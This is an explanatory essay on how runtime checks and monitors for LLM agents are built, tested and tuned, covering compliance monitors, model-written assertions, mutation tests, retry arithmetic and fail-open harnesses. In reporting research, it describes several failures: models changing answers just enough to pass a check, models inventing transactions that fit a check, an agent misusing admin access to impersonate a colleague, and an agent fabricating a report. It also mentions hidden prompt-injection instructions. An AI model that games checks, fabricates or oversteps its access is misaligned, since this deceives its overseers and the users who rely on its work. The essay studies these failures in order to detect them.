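A violation can be harmless in customer service too. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded tau2-bench runs of Claude 3.7, an old model, against the written policies. On every task, at least one of the model's four attempts failed or broke a rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was left out of the check, the share of tasks where all four attempts succeeded without a violation rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain.

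Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a run can leave a system in an inconsistent state if the agent is halfway through a transaction. For example, the ledger might show an invoice as paid when the agent never sent the transfer.

They also used the compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model. The score made up half of the reward, and the rest depended on correct answers and similarity to the reference run. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, which suggests that the untrained model had often repeated steps without making progress. These gains can't all be credited to the compliance score, because the reward also favoured correct answers. The trained model still never solved the tasks that combine nested loops with branches.

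### What counts as an approval

A monitor can detect a manager's approval of an invoice only indirectly, through a tool call, a database field or an email. Other code has to determine whether that input counts as approve(731, 1,080.00). If this code is wrong, the monitor will apply even a correct rule to incorrect facts.

A monitor that treats "731" and "INV-0731" as different invoices will let the agent pay the same invoice twice. A monitor can also record a payment at the wrong time. If it marks an invoice as paid when the agent proposes the payment and the bank then refuses it, the monitor will block a legitimate second attempt. If it waits for a confirmation that never arrives, it will allow a duplicate payment. Reading the state back after the call helps with both timing problems.

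Facts that exist only in conversation, such as a customer's consent to a change, are harder to capture. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which only records the customer's approval in the trace. Their rules can then require this call before the change. But if the agent mistakes "that sounds reasonable, let me think about it" for consent and calls the tool, the trace still satisfies the rule. A confirmation button that only the customer can press would be better evidence.

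ContrAgent uses text matching to stop attackers who hide instructions in emails or web pages. It treats a payment account or email address as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message. This works when the agent copies the account or address, but it doesn't track information that the model has rewritten.

Missing rules can be a bigger weakness than the mapping. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, ContrAgent caught 75.1% of them. With perfect information about the most influential fact, whether the requested action had succeeded, it still caught only 75.4%. Most of the missed runs broke requirements that no rule covered. But the facts in SOPBench are unusually easy to read, since they mostly concern which tools the agent called and whether the calls succeeded.

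### Checking the plan before the run

A monitor finds a gap in a procedure only when a run reaches it. Suppose the procedure skips approval for invoices under 500.00, but its payment step requires an approved amount. The monitor would report nothing until the first small invoice arrived. A static check examines every path through the procedure, so it could find the gap before the agent has handled any invoice.

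*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) performs static checks with Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. It represents a workflow as a graph of steps and first checks the graph's structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written. It then checks that the postconditions of earlier steps guarantee the preconditions of each later one. Language models write these conditions from each step's instructions.

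The proof needs an assumption about the model, which Wang and colleagues call *LLMExec*. For every step v and every situation Π,

if Π satisfies the preconditions of v, then running v can produce a situation Π′ that satisfies its postconditions.

The static check assumes that each step's result satisfies its postcondition. For the invoice agent, the reading step's precondition might be that the scan is legible, and its postcondition that the recorded total equals the one on the page. The static check assumes that the model reads the total correctly, then proves that the later steps are compatible. If the model misread the total as 1,800.00, that assumption would be false, but the proof would still be valid.

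Wang and colleagues used five models to compare workflows that passed the static check with workflows that failed it. Those that passed did 14.8% better on 50 hard software repairs and 9.1% better on 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows with consistent conditions may also have clearer instructions, which could explain part of the difference.

Their system tests the assumption after a run by comparing the recorded results with each step's postconditions. Ordinary code or Lean can check some postconditions, such as whether a reply has the required fields. If a postcondition is stated only in words, another language model judges whether the step met it.

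## Can models write the checks, and how are the checks tested?

Lean4Agent relies on language models to write the conditions for each step of a workflow. People could write them, but *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) points out that writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work, and that the contracts go out of date when the tools change. A model can draft checks from existing material, such as prompts, tool documentation and traces. However, these drafts are also model output, so they can contain silent errors too.

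### Checks from prompts

Developers often respond to a bad output by adding a sentence to the prompt. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns these additions into assertions. In its example, a model explains to users of a streaming service why they might like a movie. The developer adds a limit of 100 words, and later an instruction not to mention the user's ethnicity. The output may still break these rules, but each added sentence records a requirement that a program could test.

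SPADE compares every version of a prompt with the previous one. For each change, GPT-4 first lists criteria in words and then writes Python functions that test them. Some of these functions ask a language model a yes-or-no question. For a vague criterion such as "concise", GPT-4 might write one function that counts sentences, another that counts words and a third that asks a model. A handful of changes can produce more than 50 candidate functions, many of them redundant or wrong.

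To choose among them, SPADE needs outputs that the developer has labelled good or bad, about 75 per pipeline in the tests. It looks for the smallest set of checks that reaches a required detection rate on these outputs without exceeding a permitted false-alarm rate. It has to evaluate the checks together because false alarms add up. If two checks have false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, their combined rate f satisfies

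max(f₁, f₂) ≤ f ≤ f₁ + f₂.

Ten checks that each reject 2% of correct outputs could therefore reject anywhere from 2% to 20% together.

The labelled outputs may not include every kind of mistake. For example, if none of the labelled notes is too long, a length check catches nothing, and a search for the smallest set of checks would drop it. SPADE therefore adds a penalty for leaving out a check, unless GPT-4 judges that a chosen check already catches the same failures. On nine pipelines, SPADE selected 14% fewer checks and had a 21% lower false-alarm rate than simpler methods.

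People can also change their standards while they are labeling outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a tool that suggests criteria, writes several checks for each one and keeps the checks that agree best with a person's grades. They watched nine practitioners use it and found what they call criteria drift, in which grading outputs changes the criteria people grade by. For example, a clerk might start by requiring the agent to record the total printed on the invoice, then see an invoice with a deposit already paid and decide that the agent should record the amount still due. The clerk's earlier grades would then reflect the old rule, and so would any check chosen to match them.

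*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly, with 12,623 criteria for their outputs, written as sentences rather than code. For a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, "no more than five highlights" is a good criterion because a program can count them. Vir and colleagues reject "specific and not generic" as too vague to measure and "free of spelling mistakes" as unrelated to this task.

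GPT-4o wrote the reference criteria. Its first attempt missed 1.35 criteria per prompt on average, according to a manual review, so the researchers had it add missing criteria and then remove poor ones. In 200 of the resulting lists, human reviewers added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2. However, omissions are easier to overlook when correcting a finished list, as these reviewers did, than when writing one from scratch.

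The benchmark scores a model by how closely its criteria match the reference criteria in meaning. Two small open models, trained on part of the dataset, scored 20.93% higher than GPT-4o on average. That shows they learned to write criteria similar to the reference criteria. The score doesn't measure how many wrong outputs the criteria would catch or how many correct outputs they would reject.

### Checks from tool documentation and traces

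Babu and Iyer tested whether models can infer a tool's contract. They invented 100 tools for calendars, email and files, wrote a correct contract for each, and gave models varying amounts of information. They scored the inferred preconditions and effects with F1, which combines the share of inferred conditions that are correct with the share of correct conditions that the model found, and has a maximum of 1.

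| What the model sees | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Whole contract right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The same, plus the schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The same, plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| The same, plus traces (Claude Opus 4.8 only) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The first four rows are averages over several models. Schemas and documentation made the preconditions almost perfect but the effects slightly worse. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events. The next tool, though, needs the identifier of one event, which appears in a trace after the search.

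Small mistakes like this can block a whole workflow. Babu and Iyer used the contracts to hide every tool except the one needed next. Contracts that Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation revealed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps and no tool at 7.8%. Contracts inferred with traces revealed the right tool at every step. But the traces came mostly from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks, and the test also followed correct runs, so this result may not carry over to new tasks.

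Four models then attempted 102 tasks. They succeeded 98.0% of the time with the inferred contracts, 99.0% with the handwritten ones and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. Babu and Iyer excluded a fifth model from these averages because it failed nearly every task, even with the handwritten contracts. The tools returned prepared results, so the experiment didn't include real failures or irreversible actions.

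Traces of successful calls are better evidence of a call's effects than of its preconditions. If every payment in the log was made on a weekday, the log doesn't show whether the bank requires weekday payments. Rules mined statistically from clean runs have the same weakness. Failed calls would help identify preconditions, but the experiments made little use of them.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AgentRx, that generates checks for a single run. It starts with the tool schemas and any written policy, then adds constraints as it processes the trace. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the available options in the tool's reply, and the count contradicted the agent's claim. Code tests some constraints and a language model tests the others. A judge model then uses the violations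 to identify the step from which the run never recovered.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs in which people had marked this step:

| Failed runs | Judge alone finds the step | Judge with violations finds the step |
|---|---|---|
| 39 retail customer-service runs | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| 42 investigations of cloud incidents | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| 44 web and file tasks | 32.6% | 34.1% |
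| 45 runs from earlier studies | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gains on cloud incidents and web tasks are small enough to be noise. All 170 runs had failed, so the results don't show how often AgentRx would report a violation in a successful run. Some of the violations it reported in these failed runs were misleading. In one web task, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF, but the reported evidence concerned a safety filter that blocked it much later. Barke and colleagues therefore let the judge overrule violations. Diagnosis cost $0.18 per run in a cheaper version that generates all constraints at once, and $0.05 with the judge alone.

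### When the check has the same fault as the output

A model can write a check that accepts everything. Shankar and colleagues show a generated function meant to test whether a movie note mentions the genre. It reads the genre from a field called `movie_genre`. If that field doesn't exist, it searches the note for an empty string, which every note contains. The example's prompt has fields for personal information, movie information and the movie's name, but none for the genre, so the function would accept every note.

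Other generated checks test the wrong thing. Some users of an early SPADE prototype had told their chatbots to avoid unrelated ideas. To check this, GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry, I did not find anything related". The result depended on the chatbot's wording rather than on whether it had stayed on the subject.

A check can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that the invoice's subtotal already includes tax, and therefore returns a total of 900.00 instead of 1,080.00. If the same model writes the check, the check may require the total to equal the subtotal. It would then accept the wrong total and reject the right one.

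Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, measured how often wrong formal specifications run without an error. Models translated problems from English into formal specifications, and a solver used these to compute the answers. Of 1,495 wrong specifications, 1,230 (82.3%) ran without an error. The share was 88.0% for logic problems, 39.1% for constraint problems such as optimisation, and 100% for planning. For logic and constraint problems, the researchers counted a specification as wrong only if it gave the wrong answer, so they missed any faulty ones that happened to give the right answer.

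Asking the same model to review its specification made the results worse in many cases. On logic problems, the model flagged every wrong specification as faulty, but also 90.6% of the correct ones. Across all the problems, the resulting rewrites broke 11.8% of the correct specifications, and they broke more specifications than they fixed.

Vaccarino and colleagues built DRAGO, which replaces the model's review with fixed checks. For example, it compares the number of objects in a planning problem with the number in the specification, and tests whether a logic problem's premises contradict each other. DRAGO keeps a rewritten specification only if it still runs and the checks find less wrong with it. It broke only 1.3% of the correct specifications, and its accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher than with the model's own reviews.

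DRAGO's checks also raised many false alarms. On logic problems, they flagged 42.6% of the correct specifications, along with 95.3% of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that they flag any conclusion the premises neither prove nor refute, although "uncertain" is the right answer to about a third of the problems. Most of these false alarms were harmless, because DRAGO rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

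Asking the model again is a poor substitute for an independent check. On 500 hard logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer to about 114. When it wrote three separate specifications for each problem, the results differed on only 7 of the 500. A harness that relied on disagreement to detect errors would have missed nearly all of them.

Even the test data contained silent errors. In one set of planning problems, a program generated the English text from correct specifications. A bug in its template produced sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1", with the robot's name where the tile's name should be, and another bug reversed the positions of neighbouring tiles. Half of the 6,172 problems had both faults, and models that translated the text faithfully scored zero on those problems. The problems were written and scored automatically, so nobody had to read them and the bugs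 could persist.

People also write faulty checks. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990), 24 programmers wrote checks for an aerospace program, first from the requirements alone and then by adding checks to an existing version of the program. Their skill at writing useful checks varied greatly. Some checks that could have found an error missed it because they were in the wrong place, and many reported errors that didn't exist. Still, the checks found faults that a comparison of 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs had missed, apparently because the checks could examine intermediate values.

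### Testing a check on the invoice total

Suppose a model writes this check for the invoice agent:

```
def total_adds_up(invoice):
    if "total_amount" not in invoice:
        return True
    return invoice["total_amount"] == invoice["subtotal"] + invoice["tax"]
```

The formula is right, but the agent's records call the field `total`, so the function returns True for every invoice. A test on 1,000 correct invoices would find no false alarms, and the check would appear to work.

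Deliberate errors reveal the problem quickly. Software testers call this approach mutation: they change something correct in a small way and see whether the tests notice. Here, the tester starts with the correct record (900.00 plus 180.00 tax, total 1,080.00) and changes one or two values. The tester also adds an unusual but correct invoice, to look for false alarms:

| Test record | Right result | Check as written | With the field name corrected |
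|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Accept | Accepts | Accepts |
| Total 1,800.00, two digits swapped | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| Total 900.00, copied from the subtotal | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| No total | Reject | Accepts | Accepts |
| Subtotal 1,620.00 and total 1,800.00 | Reject | Accepts | Accepts |
| Correct invoice with a 50.00 discount after tax, total 1,030.00 | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |

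Even with the field name corrected, the function needs to return False when the total is missing, and its formula needs a term for discounts. The wrong subtotal and total still add up, so catching them takes a second rule, such as the one on line amounts. Khattab and colleagues ran a mutation test when they replaced every amount with 999.99.

Labelled outputs from real runs are also necessary, because a tester may not think of the mistakes the model makes. But they are an inefficient way to measure the detection rate when errors are rare. If 2% of totals are wrong, a random sample of 75 invoices contains 1.5 wrong totals on average and has a 22% chance of containing none (0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 0.22). The sample is more useful for measuring false alarms, but the estimate is still imprecise. Even if a check accepts all of about 75 correct invoices, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4%,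 twice the rate of wrong totals.

Once the check is running, someone can review a sample of its flags and calculate what share point to real errors. Each check needs its own figure, because a useful group of checks can include one like the baggage gate, where only 5% of rejections were correct. The reviewer should also compare some accepted invoices with the originals to look for errors the check missed.

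All these tests call the check directly. They can't show whether the harness runs it on every invoice, or whether a failed check stops the payment. To find out, a tester can put a wrong total into a test copy of the whole system and see whether the payment goes through.

### Eight weeks with one production agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how such checks performed in a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 declarative checks, which state in a configuration file what must be true of the system. Over eight weeks, it had 22 failures during which every automatic indicator reported normal operation. These failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

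In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging bug saved the error message where the next step expected research notes. The model received several of these messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The system sent the analysis to the user as an ordinary report. Redirecting the log messages to a separate channel would have prevented this.

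Wu examined the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks that existed beforehand could have caught them:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| No existing check covered that kind of problem | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat | 13 (87%) |

The zero can't be read as a detection rate, because any problem the checks stopped would not have become a silent incident and so could not appear among the 15. The 12 incidents are more informative because they show that most of the failures involved something nobody had thought to check.

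Sixty-seven of the checks did nothing because their code was in a different field of the configuration file from the one the program read. For months, the program ran an empty string for each of them and recorded a pass. The operators discovered this when they deliberately broke the system to test a new check and the check didn't fail. In another incident, a summary counted checks that had failed but ignored those that had crashed, so it reported that all invariants held.

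A person reading the agent's output found about 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest looked shallow or a message hadn't arrived. The operators now set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output. They also added a model that reviews the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had faults too and once reported that a complete text was cut off.

These results come from one system, and its operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents themselves. Claude also helped build the system and drafted the paper. Wu calls the 70% a qualitative share and says it may reflect an unusually attentive user. The study leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended.

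## How strict should checks be?

Tests can measure a check's detection rate and false-alarm rate, but they can't establish whether those rates justify stopping a payment. That also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much harm a stopped payment or a missed error causes.

A check that was good enough for an old model may raise too large a share of false alarms for a better one. Suppose 2% of invoice totals are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 invoices, it catches 16 of the 20 wrong totals and rejects 49 of the 980 correct ones, so about a quarter of its 65 alarms are real. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the same check catches one or two errors and still raises about 50 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms are real.

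False alarms also accumulate over a long run. If each of n independent checks rejects correct work at a rate a, a correct run passes them all with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. With 50 checks and a 1% false-alarm rate, that is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so the checks stop about 39% of correct runs. To stop only 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The checks stop fewer correct runs if false alarms tend to fall on the same runs, for example because one unusual invoice breaks several rules.

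### Weighing a stop against a missed error

Some checks produce a score, such as how far a total lies from the supplier's usual amounts, and the company chooses the score at which the check raises an alarm. Suppose each alarm costs 5 euros of a clerk's time, and the clerk corrects every error the check flags. With 2% of totals wrong, the cost per 1,000 invoices depends on what a missed error costs:

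| Setting | Wrong totals flagged | Correct totals flagged | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 400 | 2,000 | 14,400 |
| Lenient | 50% | 0.5% | 275 | 1,075 | 7,275 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 405 | 725 | 3,205 |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 1,095 | 1,175 | 1,795 |

The lenient setting is cheapest when a miss costs 20 euros, the medium one at 100 and the strict one at 720. In general, if an output has a probability p of being wrong, a stop costs S and a missed error costs M, stopping pays when

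p > S / M.

If an overpayment is 720 euros and a stop costs 5 euros, an alarm is worth raising if it has at least about a 0.7% chance of being real, or one in 144. This assumes that the clerk examines every alarm with the same care, which is doubtful when nearly all are false.

Dip and colleagues made a similar calculation for SilentGuard, which withholds counts that fail its checks. They gave one point for each correct answer and subtracted λ points for each wrong one. On the faults it was designed for, SilentGuard scored better than an unguarded agent whenever λ exceeded 0.2. When agents had to list records and the faults were new, λ had to exceed 1.9, because withholding also removed many correct lists. These figures cover only runs with a fault.

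### Retrying until the check passes

A stop costs less if the agent can simply try again. Suppose 70% of attempts are right, 20% are wrong and the check catches them, and 10% are wrong and the check accepts them. The harness retries until an attempt passes. If every attempt has the same odds, regardless of what happened before, the share of right answers it delivers is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%,

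and the other 12.5% are silently wrong. It needs 1.25 attempts per task on average.

Without retries, the harness would deliver 80 answers per 100 tasks, 10 of them wrong. Retrying replaces the 20 stops with 17.5 right answers and 2.5 silent errors, so one in eight delivered answers is wrong with or without retries. The additional right answers may justify the additional silent errors for a search query but not for a payment.

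The assumption of equal odds often fails. The results per 100 tasks change as follows:

| What happens after a rejection | Right | Silently wrong | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness doesn't retry | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Each new attempt has the same odds | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| The model repeats its mistake until the harness gives up | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| The rejected tasks are harder than average | 80 | 20 | 0 |
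| The model changes its answer just enough to pass | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes 60 clean scans, which the model always reads correctly, and 40 poor ones. On a poor scan, an attempt is right 25% of the time, wrong and caught 50% of the time, and wrong but accepted 25% of the time. The first attempts still produce 70 right answers, 20 rejections and 10 silent errors. But only poor scans need retries, and half of the answers that eventually pass on those scans are wrong.

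*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in programming tasks. Programs that passed a short set of tests were accepted, and a much longer set showed which were actually correct. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list. One program converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed because the short tests contained no decimals.

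The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Programs for easy tasks passed within a few tries, and the harder tasks that remained were more likely to produce a wrong program that passed. Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a correct program and deducted points for a wrong one that passed. With a deduction of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models compared, even if computing cost nothing. With a large enough deduction, it was best to make no attempts.

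When weaker models' programs passed, they were also wrong more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. The models are now old. The researchers also couldn't explain why the error rate rose much faster with retries for some of them than for others. But the limit on what retries can achieve follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers.

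### What the error message changes

At temperature zero, a setting that removes randomness from word choice, a model gives the same reply to the same input. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) therefore recommends adding the faulty reply and a description of the problem to the prompt before a retry. The harness should limit the number of attempts, stop if the model repeats itself, and then hand the task to a person or a stronger model.

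The content of the message matters a lot. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave two small open models 50 simple text games and up to four attempts at each. The model had to write a short plan of commands, and ordinary code rejected any command the game didn't allow at that point, such as opening a chest that was already open.

| Message after a rejection | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
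|---|---|---|
| The number of the invalid command | 28% | 16% |
| The same, plus the command itself | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus a list of permitted commands | 72% | 58% |

Writing the full message as prose instead of labelled fields made almost no difference. In a smaller test with 15 games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight led to no additional wins with the shortest message. With the list of permitted commands, the higher limit led to one more win for Qwen and two more for Llama.

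An error message can also do harm. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of models on interactive search tasks, reports that retrying silently worked better than showing the model its error, because models that saw the invalid query often repeated it. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Both results are consistent with the idea that a message helps if it contains something the model can use to choose a different answer.

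But a list of permitted answers can also turn a detectable error into a silent one. In Ray and Goyal's games, a permitted but useless command still loses the game. If the invoice agent invents a supplier number and the rejection lists the 400 valid ones, the agent can pick a valid number that belongs to the wrong company, and the lookup will accept it. If the agent misreads the total as 1,800.00 and is told that the total must equal the subtotal plus the tax, it can raise the subtotal to 1,620.00 to pass the check. It is safer to ask the model to read all three figures again from the scan, without showing it the rejected values.

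The models that invented transactions in AccountingBench fitted their output to a check in the same way. To prevent one version of this, SilentGuard accepts a count only if the agent's query had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Without this rule, an agent could drop a filter that caused trouble, pass the check on the simpler query and report that count.

Retries also add time and expense. In Verma's study of schemas, each run had three steps, so it needed at least three model calls. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96 on the same set of questions. Some of the extra calls probably happened because error messages mentioned only the code-block markers when the output also broke the length limit. The prompt also omitted one rule, which a model could discover only by breaking it. A harness can avoid some of these calls by removing the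 markers itself and reporting every violation at once.

### Hard and soft assertions

Programmers have to decide what happens if the model's output still fails a check after the last retry. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) offers two options, `Assert` and `Suggest`, in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of model calls. Both add the failed output and an error message to the prompt and retry up to a fixed number of times. If the retries run out, `Assert` stops the program with an error, while `Suggest` logs a warning and continues with the next step.

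In one test, the share of quizzes that models wrote in the required format rose from 37.6% to 98.8%. Across four tasks, outputs satisfied the rules up to 164% more often, but the number of high-quality responses rose by at most 37%.

DSPy has since replaced both commands. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement* guide, version 2.6 introduced `BestOfN` and `Refine`, which score each attempt and stop when one reaches a threshold. If none does, `BestOfN` returns the attempt with the highest score. This is closer to `Suggest` than to `Assert`, so a programmer who wants the program to halt has to test the returned answer again.

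`Refine` also gets feedback from a model between attempts, and that model receives the scoring function's code. The code can make the feedback specific, but it also reveals exactly what the check accepts. In the guide's example, the question is what the capital of Belgium is, and any one-word answer gets full marks, so "Paris" would pass.

### Choosing a response

Stopping and continuing are not the only options. For an invoice agent, the main ones are:

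| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log the violation | A new check with an unknown false-alarm rate | Nobody reads the log |
| Warn the model | A check with known exceptions, if the agent has another source | The agent uses the value anyway |
| Retry | Formatting mistakes and brief faults | A wrong answer passes, or a payment runs twice |
| Withhold the value | An exact check on data that the agent only reads | The task ends without an answer |
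| Halt the run | An action that nobody can undo | The run leaves work half finished |
| Ask a person | Errors that cost far more than a review | The reviewer approves everything |

SilentGuard's counting tests showed that a warning can leave nearly as many wrong answers as no check at all, while withholding results removes most of them. But withholding makes sense only if the check is reliable. An early version of SilentGuard also withheld results that failed rules mined from past data, and it completed fewer tasks because some of those results were good. In a later test on 80 workflows, the task completion rate was 32.1% with withholding on such rules and 33.5% with warnings, a difference small enough to be chance.

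If an action can be undone, the harness can also keep part of the work. *EditPPT* (2026) describes an agent that edits presentation slides. If an attempt makes correct changes but misses some, the next attempt continues from there. If an attempt makes a wrong change, the harness restores the slide and starts again. After three failed attempts, the harness keeps the most complete version without wrong edits, or restores the original if there is none. The final slide may be incomplete, so the user needs to know which changes are missing. The checker is a language model, so it may also miss a wrong edit.

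A company could have a new check only log violations at first, then let it stop payments once a review shows that nearly all its flags are real errors.

### When the check itself crashes

A check is a program, so it can fail before returning a result. When that happens, a fail-open harness allows the action and a fail-closed harness blocks it. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates fail open so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work.

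Failing open, which means accepting an output when its check crashes, is risky because crashes and wrong outputs often occur together. Suppose a check subtracts the subtotal and tax from the total and tests whether the result is zero. If the model returns "see attached" as the total, the subtraction raises an error because the total is text. A fail-open harness then accepts the value, even though a basic type check would have rejected it. An attacker who knows that the harness fails open can also try to crash the check on purpose.

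Failing closed can also block legitimate work. If the purchase-order database is down for an hour, no check that needs it can run, and the agent can't pay anyone. That is usually acceptable, because payments can wait an hour. For a step that only drafts an email for a clerk to read, failing open would be reasonable. In both cases, it helps to have a third result besides pass and fail, such as "not checked". The harness can then run the check again when the database is back, and nobody will mistake a crashed check for a pass, a mistake that occurred in the personal-assistant system that Wu studied.

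### Why people switch checks off

Programmers have traditionally removed checks from finished programs to make them faster. In *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973), Hoare compared this to a sailor wearing a life jacket on dry land and taking it off at sea. Python still makes this easy, because it skips every `assert` statement when a program is run with the `-O` option. A harness that guards payments with `assert can_pay(call, state)` would then pay without checking anything. An ordinary `if` statement that raises an error would still run.

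For agents, speed is rarely a good reason to remove a check written in ordinary code, because the model call usually takes far longer than the check. Checks that call another model or send extra queries add more overhead. In Dip and colleagues' tests, runs with a fault averaged 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 47.2 seconds with a model as judge, although SilentGuard used more tokens.

False alarms are a more serious problem. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers about programs that search code for likely mistakes, and found that false alarms and the way the tools presented their warnings were among the main reasons for not using them. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), who sold such a tool, reported that people started to ignore it when more than about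 30% of its warnings were false.

By that standard, users would soon abandon the check at the start of this section, since 75% of its alarms are false. To lower that share to 30% with the same detection rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.7%. The 30% is only a rough guide, since developers and accounts clerks may differ in how many false alarms they tolerate.

Pressure to finish makes the problem worse. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop deliveries because a check has blocked its invoice. If the only way to pay is to turn off the check, someone will probably do so and may forget to turn it back on. The harness can instead let a manager approve that one payment, and it can record who approved it and why. Many such approvals would also show that the check needs repair.

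### Ariane 5

Stopping at the first error can cause a disaster. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. One part of it aligned the sensors before launch and kept running during the first seconds of flight, though it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value was too large to fit. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because the value could not get that large on Ariane 4.

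The conversion raised an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer processed as real measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that didn't exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

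The value that caused the error was correct, so the error was a false alarm. It occurred because the software relied on an assumption about the flight path that was true only for Ariane 4. Shutting down would have made sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup could have taken over, but the software fault affected both units. The board also pointed out that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. Discarding the unneeded alignment result would have been enough to avoid the shutdown.

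Unlike a rocket in flight, a payment agent can usually stop safely, because an unpaid invoice can wait. Even so, the agent's designers can limit what each error stops. If the agent fails to calculate an optional statistic, such as a supplier's average invoice amount, it can leave that field empty and still pay the invoice.

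## Which errors pass every check?

Making a check stricter or more lenient doesn't help with an error that satisfies its rule. At least eight kinds of error can pass in this way. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Real but wrong entity | Books the invoice under another supplier with a similar name |
| Plausible wrong value | Reads the total of 1,080.00 as 1,800.00 |
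| Omission | Skips one of the invoices in its inbox |
| Outdated data | Plans to pay after 30 days because the supplier's record doesn't show that the term is now 14 |
| Consistent fabrication | Invents lines, tax and a total that add up because half of the scan is blank |
| Misread request | Pays the invoices due in March when the manager meant those dated in March |
| Error shared by both sides | Enters a price of 54.00 instead of 45.00 in the purchase order, and the supplier bills from that order |
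| Permitted but unwanted action | Pays an approved invoice while the manager is disputing it by phone |

Agents make similar mistakes in recorded runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives an example of omission in which an agent had to find the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the Western Conference but looked at only one of the conference's two divisions.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a permitted but unwanted action by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and used that access to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

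The next table shows how five kinds of check would handle the invoice examples. Consistency rules compare fields with one another or with the text of the invoice, and extra queries are further questions to the same tool.

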